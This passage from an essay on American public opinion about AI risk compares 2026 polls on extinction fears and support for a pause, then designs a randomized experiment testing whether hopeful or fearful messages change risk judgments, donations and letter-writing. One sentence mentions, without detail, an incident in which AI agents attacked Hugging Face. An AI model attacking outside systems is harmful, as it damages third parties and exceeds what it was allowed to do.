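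A few days earlier, from 13 to 15 September, the firm Public First had surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports that 63 percent think AI could destroy humanity one day. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) breaks that figure down into 17 percent who think it almost certain, 20 percent who see a significant risk and 26 percent who see a moderate one. In the same survey, 48 percent wanted AI development to pause and 31 percent wanted it to continue. Only 37 percent called the risk significant or worse, so at least one adult in ten wanted a pause without rating the risk that high.

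Other polls from this period point the same way, although their questions differ:

| Poll | When | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) | February–March 2026 | 17% expect AI to have a positive effect on the country over ten years, 42% a negative one; 65% say the government has regulated too little |
| Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) | Published 30 September 2026 | 73% are concerned about a potential threat to human survival; 86% support independent safety standards for AI companies |
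| AP-NORC, in Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* | October 2026 | 64% say AI is developing too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slowly |

These figures don't prove that fear works. A poll taken once can't show whether people were responding to warnings about AI, to the incidents behind those warnings, or to what AI was doing at their workplaces. The Politico survey began the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, when warnings from AI researchers were in the news. But Annenberg had found widespread pessimism months before that, and before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

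The same problem affects comparisons between people. CBS found that those who expect AI to take jobs are more pessimistic about it in other ways. The affect heuristic would explain this, since a person who dislikes AI because she expects it to take jobs might then judge it dangerous. But both opinions might come from distrust of AI companies, or from what she reads. The polls also don't refute the worry about complacency. Most Americans expect medical breakthroughs and still want AI to slow down, but perhaps they would want this more strongly if they had heard less about the breakthroughs.

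### An experiment on existential hope

A direct test would randomly assign people to read a warning about AI, a description of a good future, both, or a neutral text about AI, with all the readings equally long. Half of each group would also read about a practical remedy, such as inspections of large training runs. This would separate hope for the good future from hope that people can avoid the danger.

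Afterwards, participants would rate AI's risks and benefits on separate scales and say whether they supported a pause. They would also receive ten dollars to keep or to divide between a group that works on present harms and one that works to prevent extinction. Unlike the ratings, this would force the kind of choice governments face. Participants could also write to their representative. The researchers would contact everyone again a month later to see which effects had lasted.

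| Claim | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| People need hope to act | Those who read both texts give more and write more letters than those who read only the warning |
| Hope breeds complacency | Those who read both texts support a pause less than those who read only the warning |
| The affect heuristic applies to AI | The good future lowers judged risk, and the warning lowers judged benefit |
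| Doom distracts | The warning reduces gifts to the group that works on present harms |

The first two claims could both turn out to be true. Hopeful readers might write more letters and ask for less caution in them.

The experiment would have to be large, because even the best climate messages moved policy support by only about 2.5 points out of 100. If people's answers typically vary by 25 points, detecting a change that small takes about 1,600 people in each group. Comparing the warning alone with the warning plus the good future would therefore take 6,400 people across the four main groups. Testing whether the good future has a different effect on people who have also read the warning would take about 12,800, somewhat more than Hoes and Gilardi recruited across their three experiments.

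Results from the public might not apply to the people who make decisions about AI. Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important*, tested messages on one such group, American state legislators, who found stories about AI as persuasive as expert information. But only a handful of people run the leading AI companies, too few for any experiment to show whether hope makes them careful or reckless.
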